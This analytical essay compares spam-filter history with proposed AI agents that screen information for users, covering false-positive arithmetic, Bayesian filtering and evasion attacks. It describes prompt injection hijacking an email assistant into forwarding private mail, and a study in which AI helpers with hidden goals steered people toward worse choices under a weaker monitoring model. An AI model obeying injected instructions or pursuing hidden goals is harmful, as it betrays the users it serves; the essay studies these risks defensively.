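# AI Agents as Personal Epistemic Gatekeepers: Lessons from Spam Filtering

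## What a filter decides and what an AI gatekeeper would decide

A spam filter sorts incoming mail before the recipient sees it. It delivers some messages and diverts the rest to a junk folder, holds them in quarantine or deletes them. People have left this decision to software for more than two decades, and most rarely think about it. An AI gatekeeper is an AI agent that decides for one person what reaches them and how far they should believe it. It would typically run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. It could judge email, news articles, social media posts, recorded voices, video and the claims of other AI agents.

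A spam filter and an AI gatekeeper both make judgments that the person would otherwise have made, often before the person knows there was anything to judge. But they make different kinds of judgments, and how much we can learn from the history of spam filtering depends on where those judgments differ.

### Unwanted, dangerous, inauthentic

A message can be "bad" because the recipient does not want it, because it would do harm, or because it is not what it appears to be. Spam filters developed around the first of these. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists (shared lists of servers or domains whose mail subscribers refuse), defines spam as unsolicited bulk email and says the issue is "about consent, not content". A message is spam if it was sent in bulk to people who had not given verifiable permission, whether it is an advert, a scam, a begging letter or the offer of a free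 lunch. A job enquiry from a stranger is normal mail under this definition because it is not bulk, and so is a newsletter whose readers signed up.

Other definitions are looser but depend just as much on the recipient. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a review of the research, describes spam as information crafted to reach many people "in spite of their wishes". Packt's guide to the open-source filter SpamAssassin limits the word to unrequested advertising and adds that one recipient's spam may be welcome to another. According to an article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, many large internet providers simply define spam as "mail our users complain about", which avoids arguments with senders over who gave permission for what.

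A message can be dangerous even if the recipient wants it, because an attachment with a virus harms whoever opens it. The Packt guide warns that anti-spam tools block only some malicious software, and tells readers to run anti-virus software as well.

An authenticity judgment is a decision whether a message or a piece of media comes from whom, and is what, it appears to be. The answers to the three questions come apart easily:

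| Item | Wanted? | Safe to open? | Authentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly offers from a shop where the reader once bought shoes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague's real report, sent from a computer with a virus | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fabricated recording of a politician, which the listener enjoys | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fraudster's invoice in the name of a regular supplier | It seems so | Yes, until someone pays it | No |

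Recipients can tell whether they want a message by looking at it, and nobody can judge this better, so a click on "report spam" is almost right by definition. Checking whether a message is dangerous takes special tools, but a technician can open the attachment on an isolated machine and watch what happens. Looking at a message often can't establish whether it is authentic, because a good forgery looks like the real thing. The recipient of the invoice has to go outside the message, by calling the supplier on a number already on file or checking a cryptographic signature. The forgeries that people have most reason to fear may not count as spam, because Spamhaus's definition covers only bulk messages and a fake written for one person is not bulk.

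### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

Filters commonly score each item on the evidence in it and treat the item as bad if the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive occurs when the filter blocks a genuine item or marks it as bad, and a false negative occurs when it lets a bad item through. Lowering the threshold catches more bad items but also blocks more genuine ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence or a better way of weighing it.

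In mail filtering, blocking a legitimate message does more harm than letting spam through. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) notes that a false positive is often a lost business letter, which the user never sees because the filter has quarantined or deleted it. The article considers a filter that loses 1 legitimate message in 1,000 "surely" preferable to one that loses nearly 1 in 40. Missed spam wastes a few seconds, but it arrives in the inbox, where the user can see the filter's error.

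That last advantage mostly disappears when the filter judges authenticity. A fake that gets past the filter looks genuine, so the user believes it and reports nothing. As with mail, genuine items that the filter blocks are out of the user's sight. So someone could rely on an authenticity filter for years with very little idea how well it works.

Nor do a filter's advertised error rates tell the user how far to trust a given warning. Suppose a filter catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. On seeing a flag, the user needs to know the filter's precision, meaning the share of flagged items that really are fake. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all incoming items that are fake. For 1,000 items, on average:

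| Fakes among 1,000 items | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |

With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, precision is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Every row of the table uses the same filter, but each row has fewer fakes than the one above. The filter raises nine or ten false alarms in every row because nearly all the items are genuine. In the bottom row, a user who disbelieves everything flagged will disbelieve about ten genuine items for each fake avoided.

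When fakes are rare, catching more of them barely improves precision. In the middle row, even if the filter caught all ten fakes, only about half of the items it flagged would be fake. Cutting the false positive rate to Virus Bulletin's 1 in 1,000 would raise precision to about 91%, while increasing the rate to 1 in 40 would lower precision to about 28%.

The example is simplified in at least one way, since real base rates vary with the situation. An unexpected request to change a supplier's bank details is far more likely to be fake than a holiday photograph from a sister, and a gatekeeper with information about its user's affairs can take this into account. The software's response to a flag also matters, because a warning that is right half the time is a good reason to check the message with a phone call but not to delete it.

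### Agents that would judge on their user's behalf

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, sets out what people might hand over to epistemic AI agents and on what terms. It defines these as agents that pursue goals related to knowledge and belief without sustained human input and actively shape the information around them. It lists the roles they may come to fill: scientists, historians, journalists and forecasters, archivists, educators, cultural creators, companions, influencers and public personas, and epistemologists, who would study the structure and limits of knowledge. The list does not include gatekeepers, but archivists come closest because they would reorganise stores of information and so affect what people can still find.

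They instead list the gatekeeper's work among the benefits they hope for. An agent might serve as an "epistemic backstop", flagging fallacies and verification errors in political speech and everyday reading as the user encounters them. It might also sit in on a consultation with a lawyer, doctor or broker to translate jargon, check the advice for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. This goes well beyond checking authenticity, since the broker is real and the user has to decide whether to believe the advice.

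Marchal and colleagues distinguish an item's origin from its truth. A real photograph with a false caption misleads without any AI-generated content, while using AI to remove a picture's background does not make the picture untrustworthy. Watermarks and signed records of origin can show who or what produced an item, but not that its content is true.

Before anyone relies on such an agent, Marchal and colleagues want it to meet conditions of three sorts:

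- Competence. The agent should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, keep its knowledge current, and check the chain of sources through which a claim arrived. If a signature in that chain is broken, it should refuse the item or warn the user.
- Falsifiability. It should present its conclusions so that someone could prove them wrong, with the evidence it used, the weight it gave to conflicting sources and the circumstances in which the conclusion would no longer hold.
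- Virtuous behaviour, by which they mean truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge, and readiness to revise a view.

They did not think that the models of early 2026 met these conditions. Those models often confused fact with opinion and sounded overconfident, and their written reasoning could be a plausible story composed afterward. Better explanations might not fix the problem. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people faced with complex explanations ignored them, or trusted the system more just because it had offered one.

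A mail filter's decisions are already falsifiable in a crude way, because the user can open the junk folder, read what the filter rejected and overrule it, even though the folder doesn't show why a message is there. An agent that reads ten articles and returns one paragraph leaves no comparable record unless its designers add one. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) says that when one fluent answer replaces searching, filtering and comparing, the user is likely to keep the "illusion of understanding" but lose the ability to audit.

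Other proposals differ mainly in how much power they give the agent. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) imagines "attention guardians" that choose what their user sees online. Today's recommendation systems infer what people like from their clicks, whereas a guardian would ask the user which posts are unwelcome and why, and work from the answers. A follow-up, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024), sketches the parts of such an agent: a statement of the user's preferences that the user can read and correct, a record of what the agent has already shown, a way of finding new material, and a model that ranks it. Because the agent selects what to show, the user never sees most of its decisions.

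Lazar also describes a weakness that older mail filters do not share. A spammer can fool a conventional filter but cannot make it follow instructions. An LLM does not reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read, so an attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. In Lazar's example, a hijacked assistant that triages email could forward all of its user's private mail to a stranger. Requiring the user's approval for every action would prevent that but remove most of the convenience. Lazar and colleagues later granted that no LLM system was immune, but judged the threat "not clearly worse" than current conditions online. That may hold for a feed reader with no other powers, but it is harder to accept for an agent with access to someone's mail.

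*Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposes a more limited role for AI. Software would screen everything a person reads and underline unsupported claims, misused citations and loaded language, but leave the text itself in place. A false positive would make the reader briefly and unfairly suspicious, but they could still read the article. The obstacle was expense, since Forethought estimated that annotating an hour's reading would cost a dollar or more, and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars, at December 2025 prices.

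*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a screening agent with 120 people. Each person did four tasks with an AI helper: choosing between job candidates, setting file permissions for a coding agent, picking a business strategy and choosing an investment fund. In two of the tasks, picked at random, the helper had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the high broker's fee. Some participants had a "warden", a second, weaker LLM that read the conversation and could advise them privately but not block anything. Helpers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it.

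But when the helper was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden wrongly treated ordinary talk about the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation.

Half of the conversations in this experiment were manipulative, a far higher share than most people are likely to meet. If only 10 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the same effects would prevent between three and four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. The number prevented would equal the number spoiled only if roughly one conversation in five were manipulative. This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious, but some are mild. In the file-access task, for instance, the warden's needless warnings mostly led people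 to offer the agent a few specific files instead of a whole folder. Even so, Wachowiak and colleagues call false positives the central problem in deploying wardens.

### What spam filters can and cannot stand in for

Unlike these proposals, spam filters have a long record of use against people determined to defeat them. Cormack observed that spam works if it evades filters and a filter works if it recognises spam, so each improvement on one side gives the other a reason to change. Forgers will have the same reason to study an authenticity filter. Mail filtering also resembles gatekeeping in that both happen silently. Professional fact-checking is closer to gatekeeping in subject matter, but fact-checkers publish their verdicts and anyone can dispute them. A spam filter acts on one person's mail, and the sender and recipient may both be unaware that it has done anything.

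The main doubt about the comparison is that unwanted content is not necessarily false. A spam filter is meant to learn what its user dislikes, and it can do so from complaints. An AI gatekeeper that learned this way would come to block unwelcome truths along with lies, and the user would probably be pleased with it. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) considers people who ask their assistants to protect them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and communities that press their members to do the same. Lazar and colleagues think the fear of such bubbles is exaggerated, because people can already shut out opposing views and most do not. That is fair evidence about people who choose their own reading, but weaker evidence about an agent that learns its user's aversions from many small rejections without being asked to.

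The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for a spam filter and an AI gatekeeper, and so is the forger's incentive to adapt. The recipient's authority to correct the filter carries over less easily. Moving a newsletter out of the junk folder settles whether the user wanted it, but a user can mistake a forged invoice for a real one. Moving that invoice out of the folder trains the filter on a mistake, and such mistakes will continue until someone checks with the supplier.

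## Paul Graham's personal Bayesian filter, 2002–2003

Spam filters that learn from their owner's mail became popular after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). Graham had spent about six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. So he replaced these rules with software that counted the words in mail he had already sorted.

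The method uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Graham told ;login: (2004), a magazine for system administrators, that he did not invent Bayesian spam filtering. Two research groups had presented such filters at a conference in 1998, but the early filters worked so poorly that people tended to conclude filtering was a dead end. Graham's version worked, and it was simple enough for doubters to program and try themselves.

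### How the filter scores a message

1. Collect two sets of mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. Graham had about 4,000 of each.
2. Split every message into tokens, meaning words and similar short strings. Include the headers, so that the filter learns server names and addresses as well as vocabulary.
3. Count how often each token occurs in each set, and double the legitimate count. Ignore the token if the two counts then add up to less than five.
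4. Divide each count by the number of messages in its set. If the results are *s* for spam and *g* for legitimate mail, the token's spam probability is *s* / (*s* + *g*), which the filter keeps between .01 and .99.
5. When a new message arrives, pick the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie farthest from .5. A token that the filter has never seen gets .4.
6. Multiply the fifteen probabilities together to get *A*. Subtract each from 1 and multiply the results together to get *B*. The message's score is *A* / (*A* + *B*).
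7. Treat the message as spam if the score is above .9.

Suppose a token occurs once each in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones. The rates are .2 and .006, so without the doubling the token's probability is .2 / .206, or about .971. Doubling the legitimate count raises the second rate to .012 and lowers the probability to about .943. Graham arrived at the doubling by trial and error, to protect legitimate mail. It halves the odds of spam that a token contributes, so if ten of a message's fifteen tokens have also occurred in legitimate mail, the doubling can cut the message's overall odds of being spam by a factor of about a thousand.

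A message might have only three telling tokens, with spam probabilities of .97, .97 and .20. Multiplying them gives .188, and multiplying .03, .03 and .80 gives .00072. The score is .188 / (.188 + .00072), or about .996. The innocent word lowers the score slightly, but the two suspicious ones outweigh it.

Few of Graham's messages scored near the middle, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. He published one exception, a spam message in which "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a spam probability of .99, while "shortest" and "mandatory" each had about .05. The fifteen tokens used to score it gave a combined probability of .9027. Without "madam", which never occurred in his legitimate mail, the other fourteen would have given about .09.

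The formula makes two assumptions that Graham knew to be wrong. One is that tokens are independent, hence the name "naive Bayes". If a message contains "sex" (.97) and "sexy" (.99), the formula gives 99.97%, which treats the second word as separate evidence even though the two tend to appear together. Graham answers in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that the method works pretty well in practice anyway. It does for sorting mail, but counting the same evidence twice makes the scores too extreme, so a score of .99 doesn't mean that 99 in 100 such messages are spam. Graham preferred probabilities to SpamAssassin's points because everyone knows what a probability means, but that is only partly true of a naive Bayes filter's scores.

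The other assumption is that an incoming message is as likely to be spam as not. Graham left out the base rate because the share of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. Leaving it out did little harm when spam was common, but would do a lot of harm in a filter that looks for rare fakes. If only 1 message in 100 were spam, the three-token message above would have a probability of about .73 instead of .996, and the filter should let it through. In a talk the following January, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), he suggested including the base rate wherever it is consistently very high or very low.

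### The results, and a letter from Egypt

One of the 1998 filters, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, caught 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. At that rate, someone who gets 50 legitimate messages a day would lose roughly one every other day. Graham's filter caught 99.5% of his spam and at first blocked none of about 4,000 legitimate messages.

Graham offered five reasons for the gap. Pantel and Lin had trained their filter on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages. They had also ignored the headers, reduced words to their roots (so that "mailing" and "mailed" became one token), used every token in a message, and done nothing to favour legitimate mail. His explanations are informed guesses, because he had not tried to reproduce their experiment and the two filters were never tested on the same mail.

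In the month to 10 January 2003, a revised version of Graham's filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages, a catch rate of about 99.75%. It also blocked three legitimate messages, bringing his total to five in about 7,740, or 0.06%. Graham was right to distrust this figure, because with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 660. The total also depends on what counts as legitimate. He left out two messages that reached him through a typing error, one meant for somebody else, and a reply from a bulk mailer he had contacted while posing as a customer.

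All of this mail was Graham's own, and he worried that it might be especially easy to filter because it was full of programming terms and much of his spam came from companies whose mail was easy to recognise.

Two of the month's three false positives were newsletters from companies he had bought from. Both companies had just switched to commercial bulk senders, and their mail had begun to look like spam. The third, which he called "a bad one", was an email from someone in Egypt, typed entirely in capitals.

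Graham's first filter would have delivered the Egyptian letter, which was typed in capitals, because it ignored case. The revised filter treated "FREE" and "free" as different tokens, and it also kept words in the subject line apart from words in the body. These changes raised its vocabulary from about 23,000 tokens to about 187,000 and made it better at catching spam, but they also made the letter resemble the "Nigerian" scam messages in his spam collection. The filter counted each capitalised word as separate evidence, although they all came from the writer's single choice to type in capitals. To illustrate with invented figures, one token with a spam probability of .8 would leave a message below the threshold, while five would give it a score of .999.

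Graham treated missed spam as a performance problem and false positives as bugs. Each blocked legitimate email had a particular cause that the programmer should find and remove, and he called his five false positives his "bug list". This worked for him because he looked at what the filter had caught, knew his correspondents and could see every token's score. Most filter users can't do all of that. He had also noticed that people with a very good filter are more likely to ignore what it catches. Developers of an AI gatekeeper could keep a bug list too, but it would contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

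Graham was somewhat reassured that the legitimate mail statistical filters block mostly sounds like spam, and that people mind missing such mail least. This is less reassuring when a filter checks authenticity, because an honest stranger who happens to write like a fraudster may have something important to say, and the recipient has no earlier mail from that person to weigh against the style.

### Filters that all differ

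Graham wanted everyone to have their own filter, partly because it would be more accurate. Each user would train it with two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in Graham's legitimate mail and never in his spam, so it worked almost like a password. Other people's mail contains different words that work this way, and spammers can't easily find out what they are.

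Graham also thought that variety among filters would slow spammers down. A spammer who wants to beat a widely used filter can install a copy and revise a message until it passes. One company already offered to run customers' mail through SpamAssassin and tell them whether it would get through. If every user's filter is different, a copy is of little use, and the spammer has to send out a test mailing after each change. A message that gets past one filter by luck is also less likely to get past others. One spam got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris", the name of a good friend, but those words would have been little help against most other users' filters.

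Jeremy Bowers, a programmer who had built Bayesian filters, disagreed. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* (Bowers, 2002) argues that spammers would train their own filters on mail freely available online and write messages that got past them. These messages would contain none of the usual signs of spam, so people would no longer recognise them at a glance either. Reporting them would only train the filter to count ordinary phrases such as "I think you should consider" as evidence of spam. Bowers predicted that Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment and that no other automatic filter could replace them.

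Some readers replied that personal filters would keep working. Bowers responded in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two* that filters for the same language share most of their vocabulary. Words particular to a user can keep legitimate mail from being blocked, but they don't help catch spam made up of neutral words. Bowers guessed that at least 80–90% of messages written to pass an average filter would pass any particular one. Users could make their filters stricter, but then they would lose legitimate mail.

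This is a good objection, and the developer of SpamSieve, a personal filter, conceded part of it. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand?* (2002), the developer agreed that better filters lead to spam that is harder to detect, but reported that only about two of the last hundred thousand spam messages he had received were really tricky.

By August 2003, AOL had released Bayesian filters and spammers were trying to get past them, but *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reports that Graham's own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. Disguising words had backfired, since the filter gave "V1agra" a spam probability of .9998, compared with .9848 for "Viagra". Adding random innocent words had not worked either, though spammers later learned to choose more effective ones.

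Graham and Bowers agreed that the hardest spam to catch would be a line or two of neutral text with a link. By August 2003, most of the spam Graham's filter missed was of this kind. Such spam is still hard to catch. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a German payment reminder from August 2026 that got past many filters. It looked like routine accounting mail, had no attachment and passed authentication for its sending domain. Its link led to a page that checked the visitor's browser and time zone before sending them on, so a simple automated scanner could easily miss the fraud. Graham had suggested that filters follow links and examine the pages, but Bowers had already argued that this would only push the arms race back one level.

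Bowers wrongly assumed that a message that got past a Bayesian filter would get past everything else. Spammers can change their wording for free, but they have to pay for domains and servers, and someone who sees the mail of millions of people can notice which domains and servers keep appearing in spam.

Graham's argument is also dated. In 2003 he was not worried that spammers would use software to rewrite a sales pitch in less suspicious language: "It would take AI to do that." Attackers now use generative AI to write phishing messages that look more legitimate and more personal, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog. An attacker who can read what someone has published about their work and friends can guess some of the private words that person's filter relies on.

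### From one person's filter to everyone's

Early evidence seemed to favour personal filters. In *OT*, a 2003 post to a Python mailing list, Peters called a single classifier for a diverse group of users "demonstrably and quantifiably much less effective". But *Combining global and personal anti-spam filtering* (2007), an IBM conference paper, found that a classifier trained on everyone's mail easily outperformed classifiers trained on each person's.

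The amount of data may explain the difference. Peters had seen excellent results for one focused mailing list in a test with 20,000 legitimate and 14,000 spam messages. Few individuals will label that many, but a large provider can collect far more. Rounthwaite reported that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, classified over two million messages sent between April and June 2003.

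Graham had begun to favour some pooling of data between users. In August 2003 he proposed a shared list of domains advertised in spam, which could grow into a list of all tokens with high spam probabilities. Users would have shared what they knew about spam and kept private what they knew about their legitimate mail. AI gatekeepers could likewise share records of known forgeries, which would be useful to every user, and keep private details such as the names of a user's suppliers.

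Large providers such as Gmail pooled data from many users. Hearn (2014), who worked on Gmail's abuse team for about four and a half years, describes its filter in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*. Gmail first ran SpamAssassin, but Google soon replaced it with a filter that gave each sending domain a reputation between 0 and 100. A reputation of 70 meant that about 30% of the domain's mail seemed to be spam. The filter calculated reputations from its own verdicts and from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", which counted for much more. Google later extended reputations to other features of a message, such as the domains in its links. If an unknown server sent a link that the filter knew to be bad, the server got a bad reputation too. A spammer who changed everything except one small detail could therefore ruin the reputations of all the new domains and servers at once.

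Pooling also lets a filter adapt faster to new spam. Under Graham's scheme, each user's filter learns about a new kind of spam after that user has received it. With a pooled filter, reports from the first recipients protect everyone else. The provider can also act on messages after delivery, which Microsoft (2026), reviewing a year of its email benchmarks, calls an increasingly important backstop.

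But a pooled filter gives spammers back the single target that Graham wanted to deny them, because anyone can open an account and send test messages to it. Google relied on secrecy rather than on differences between users' filters. *The War Against Spam*, by Google employees Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that sorting the spam folder by score would encourage users to find the filter's mistakes, but would also be very useful to spammers testing their mail. Keeping the scores secret therefore makes the filter's mistakes harder for users to find.

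Personal judgment still matters for newsletters and other bulk mail that some people want and others don't. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann) found that even an optimal filter would do badly on such mail unless it took each user's preferences into account. *Online adaptive filtering of messages* (Alspector and Kolcz, 2014), a patent assigned to AOL, describes a compromise in which a global filter blocks only what a significant number of users would probably consider spam, and a personal filter at each mailbox handles the rest.

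The providers now claim very high accuracy. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives a figure for Gmail, and Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* lists the service levels Microsoft promises its customers. The table compares these with the earlier results and with Bitdefender's score in Virus Bulletin's September 2026 test.

| Filter | Bad mail caught | Legitimate mail blocked | Source of the figures |
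|---|---|---|---|
| Pantel and Lin, 1998 | 92% | 1.16% | The filter's developers |
| Graham, 2002 | 99.5% | None in about 4,000 | Graham, from his own mail |
| Graham, January 2003 | 99.75% over one month | 5 in about 7,740 to date | Graham, from his own mail |
| Gmail, current | More than 99.9%, including phishing and malware | Not stated | Google |
| Microsoft, current | More than 99% | Fewer than 1 in 250,000 | Microsoft, as a service commitment |
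| Bitdefender, September 2026 | 99.994% | 0.00% | Răileanu and Luca, independent test |

These figures come from different sets of mail, so they can't be used to rank the filters. The independent test is the best evidence that modern filters can catch nearly all spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail, though the makers of half the tested products kept their results private.

A provider can't easily measure how much legitimate mail it blocks, because someone has to look through the blocked mail to find it. Users rarely feel the need to check their spam folders, which Taylor and colleagues take as a sign that Gmail seldom puts legitimate mail there. But users who were losing mail without knowing it would behave the same way. Later in the paper, Taylor and colleagues complain that many users hardly ever open the folder to report mistakes.

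### Who labels what is authentic?

Graham could train his filter because he knew which messages he wanted. Gmail's filter learned from the same sort of knowledge, collected from many more people. It also counted unmarked messages as "not spam" reports, and Hearn notes that most such reports come this way.

Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new spam campaign when it begins, a carelessly assembled training set could include most of the copies as examples of good mail. People don't report a forgery they believe, so the most convincing fakes would be the most likely to enter the training data as genuine.

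In most organisations, more than 90% of the emails that people report as phishing turn out to be harmless, according to cristinadagamah. It still makes sense to report a suspicious email, because a missed attack can do much more harm than a needless report. But a filter that used these reports as labels would learn mostly from false alarms.

Microsoft therefore checks the reports before relying on them. Until late 2025, its answers to customers depended largely on human graders, who often took several hours. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced a system in which LLMs assess the whole message, supported by older machine-learning models and human reviewers. Microsoft also feeds the system's verdicts back into its protection. The company says its answers are now faster and better, but gives no error rate for the grading.

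This can work for phishing because a grader can inspect the links and trace the sender without knowing the recipient. But the grader can't tell whether the recipient's supplier has really changed banks. If the recipient phones the supplier to check, the filter can't learn from the answer unless someone reports it.

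## Adding innocent words: how spammers get past a learned filter

A spammer can get past a filter that weighs innocent words against suspicious ones by adding more innocent words and leaving the sales pitch unchanged. This is usually called a good-word attack, and it can take very few words. The earlier message, with token probabilities of .97, .97 and .20, scored .996 under Graham's formula. Adding one token with a probability of .01 lowers the score to about .73, which is low enough to pass, and a second such token lowers it to about .026.

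A score of .996 means odds of about 261 to 1 that the message is spam. Adding innocent words works because each added token divides those odds by 99. The recipient still sees the same advert, with some stray words at the bottom.

The spammer still has to know which words to add. Graham had hoped that the most useful ones would be private to each user.

### Guessing the words, then testing them

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need and how hard they would be to find. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, labeled by Hotmail volunteers, and tested them on 10,000 messages sent to other users in the first eight days of May. One was a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a weight for each word and calculates each weight from that word's own counts. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which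 also adds up word weights but chooses them all together to fit the labels. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. No one would accept that rate in practice, though part of it came from users mislabelling messages or disagreeing about what spam is. A brief trial at 5% made the filters easier to attack, which suggests that real filters, whose rates have to be far lower, would be more vulnerable still.

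A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will help. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had been padding their messages with them for some time. Very common English words helped, but it took 845 or more of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The words that worked best were common in ordinary text and rare in spam. Lowd and Meek found these by comparing a public archive of spam with old public text, such as Reuters news stories from 1987 and word counts from Usenet discussion groups in 1992. With the right source, 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

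But a guesser doesn't know which source is right. The Reuters list worked best against the naive Bayes filter and worst against the maximum entropy filter, which let half of the blocked spam through only after an estimated 735 words. A spammer who has an account behind the filter can find out by experiment:

1. Start with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks. Turn the first into the second one word at a time, sending a copy to the account after each change, until the filter blocks it.
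2. The result is a message that the filter only just counts as spam. Add a single dictionary word to it and send it again.
3. If the filter now delivers the message, keep the word. Repeat with other words until the list is long enough.

A longer version of the search also ranks the words by checking which ones can outweigh a suspicious word added at the same time. The table shows how many words are needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

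| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes spam look worse | Makes spam look worse | None |
| Most common words on Usenet | 898 | 845 | None |
| Common in ordinary text, rare in spam (best source for each filter) | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

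When spammers could test words against the filters, the more accurate filter, maximum entropy, was easier to beat than naive Bayes. Suppose a word is worth 1 if it can get the median blocked message through by itself. The most helpful word was worth .13 in the naive Bayes filter and .63 in the maximum entropy filter, so two such words would be enough to beat the latter. The average innocent word was worth about .02 in both, and a spammer who guesses without testing rarely finds the few that are worth much more. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a setting that discouraged giving any word a large weight. The spammer then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that evening out the weights further would make it worse at catching ordinary spam.

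The spammer did all this with only a yes or no for each test message, without seeing a score, a reason or the weight of any word. Making the answers unreliable wouldn't help much, because the spammer could send each test several times and take the majority answer. Above all, the spammer needs many free tests.

### Retraining and its limits

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their test messages in half, padded the spam in the first half with good words and retrained the filters on it. They included several copies of the padded messages so that these would count for more against the 500,000 older ones. Then they tested the filters on the second half.

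Before retraining, padding spam with up to 100 of the first good words found (words the filter associates with legitimate mail) made the naive Bayes filter catch 63% less spam and the maximum entropy filter 99.8% less. After retraining, both filters caught about as much spam as they had before the attack, because words that spammers overuse stop being good words.

This was a single round with a fixed list of words, and a real spammer would search for new ones. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. That hope is reasonable for spam, because people recognise padded adverts at a glance and report them, but less so for forgeries, because people who are fooled don't report them.

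Another defence is to stop innocent words in one part of a message from offsetting suspicious words in another. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each message into pieces and treated the whole message as spam if any piece was. Their simplest version cut the message in half, because spammers usually put the innocent words at the beginning or the end. A spammer could get around that by spreading the words out, so other versions grouped words by how suspicious they were. These filters resisted good word attacks better than standard filters did.

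The rule works well for judging authenticity, because one false bank account number makes an invoice fraudulent even if everything else in it is genuine. But it also misclassifies legitimate emails that contain spam, such as when someone forwards a suspicious message to a friend and asks "is this real?"

### One filter, millions of mailboxes

Whether 62,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests would be reasonable for a spammer who wanted to get 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. The search takes the same effort in both cases. Graham's personal filters were therefore a better defence than their accuracy alone would suggest, since a spammer who ran all those tests would get into only one mailbox.

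That protection depends on the filters being different. Bowers had argued that they would not be different enough, and Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues found some support for this in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. People who receive similar spam will train similar filters, and in three archives of spam from 2006, about 80% of the 100 most frequent words in one month's spam were also among the top 100 in another month's.

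Karlberger and colleagues then used software to replace suspicious words with synonyms in 100 spam messages from May 2007. They chose the replacements using word probabilities from a copy of SpamAssassin they had trained. The number of messages that got past SpamAssassin rose only from 25 to 32, and past Gmail from 15 to 23. But the number that got past DSPAM, a filter whose word probabilities they had not used, rose from 25 to 56. DSPAM depended more on words than SpamAssassin, which also checked links against lists of known spam sites. A single listed link could add 10 points to a message's score, and 5 points were enough to mark it as spam.

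An attacker with a copy of the filter doesn't have to send any test messages. Google's Chrome browser has a phishing detector that runs on the user's computer, so anyone who installs Chrome gets a copy. Liang, Su and colleagues complained in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* that researchers had neglected the security of classifiers installed on users' computers. Google later added a model that examines the image of a page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) built phishing pages in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that bypassed the image model completely and still looked right to a person. Chrome has billions of users, so a page that beats one copy of the detector could be used against all of them.

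AI gatekeepers may well end up in the same position. If most of them run on a handful of commercial models, a forger can buy access to the same models and revise a fake in private until it gets past them. A mailbox provider might notice thousands of test messages that differ by one word, but the target's gatekeeper would receive only the finished forgery. The forger could also use prompt injection.

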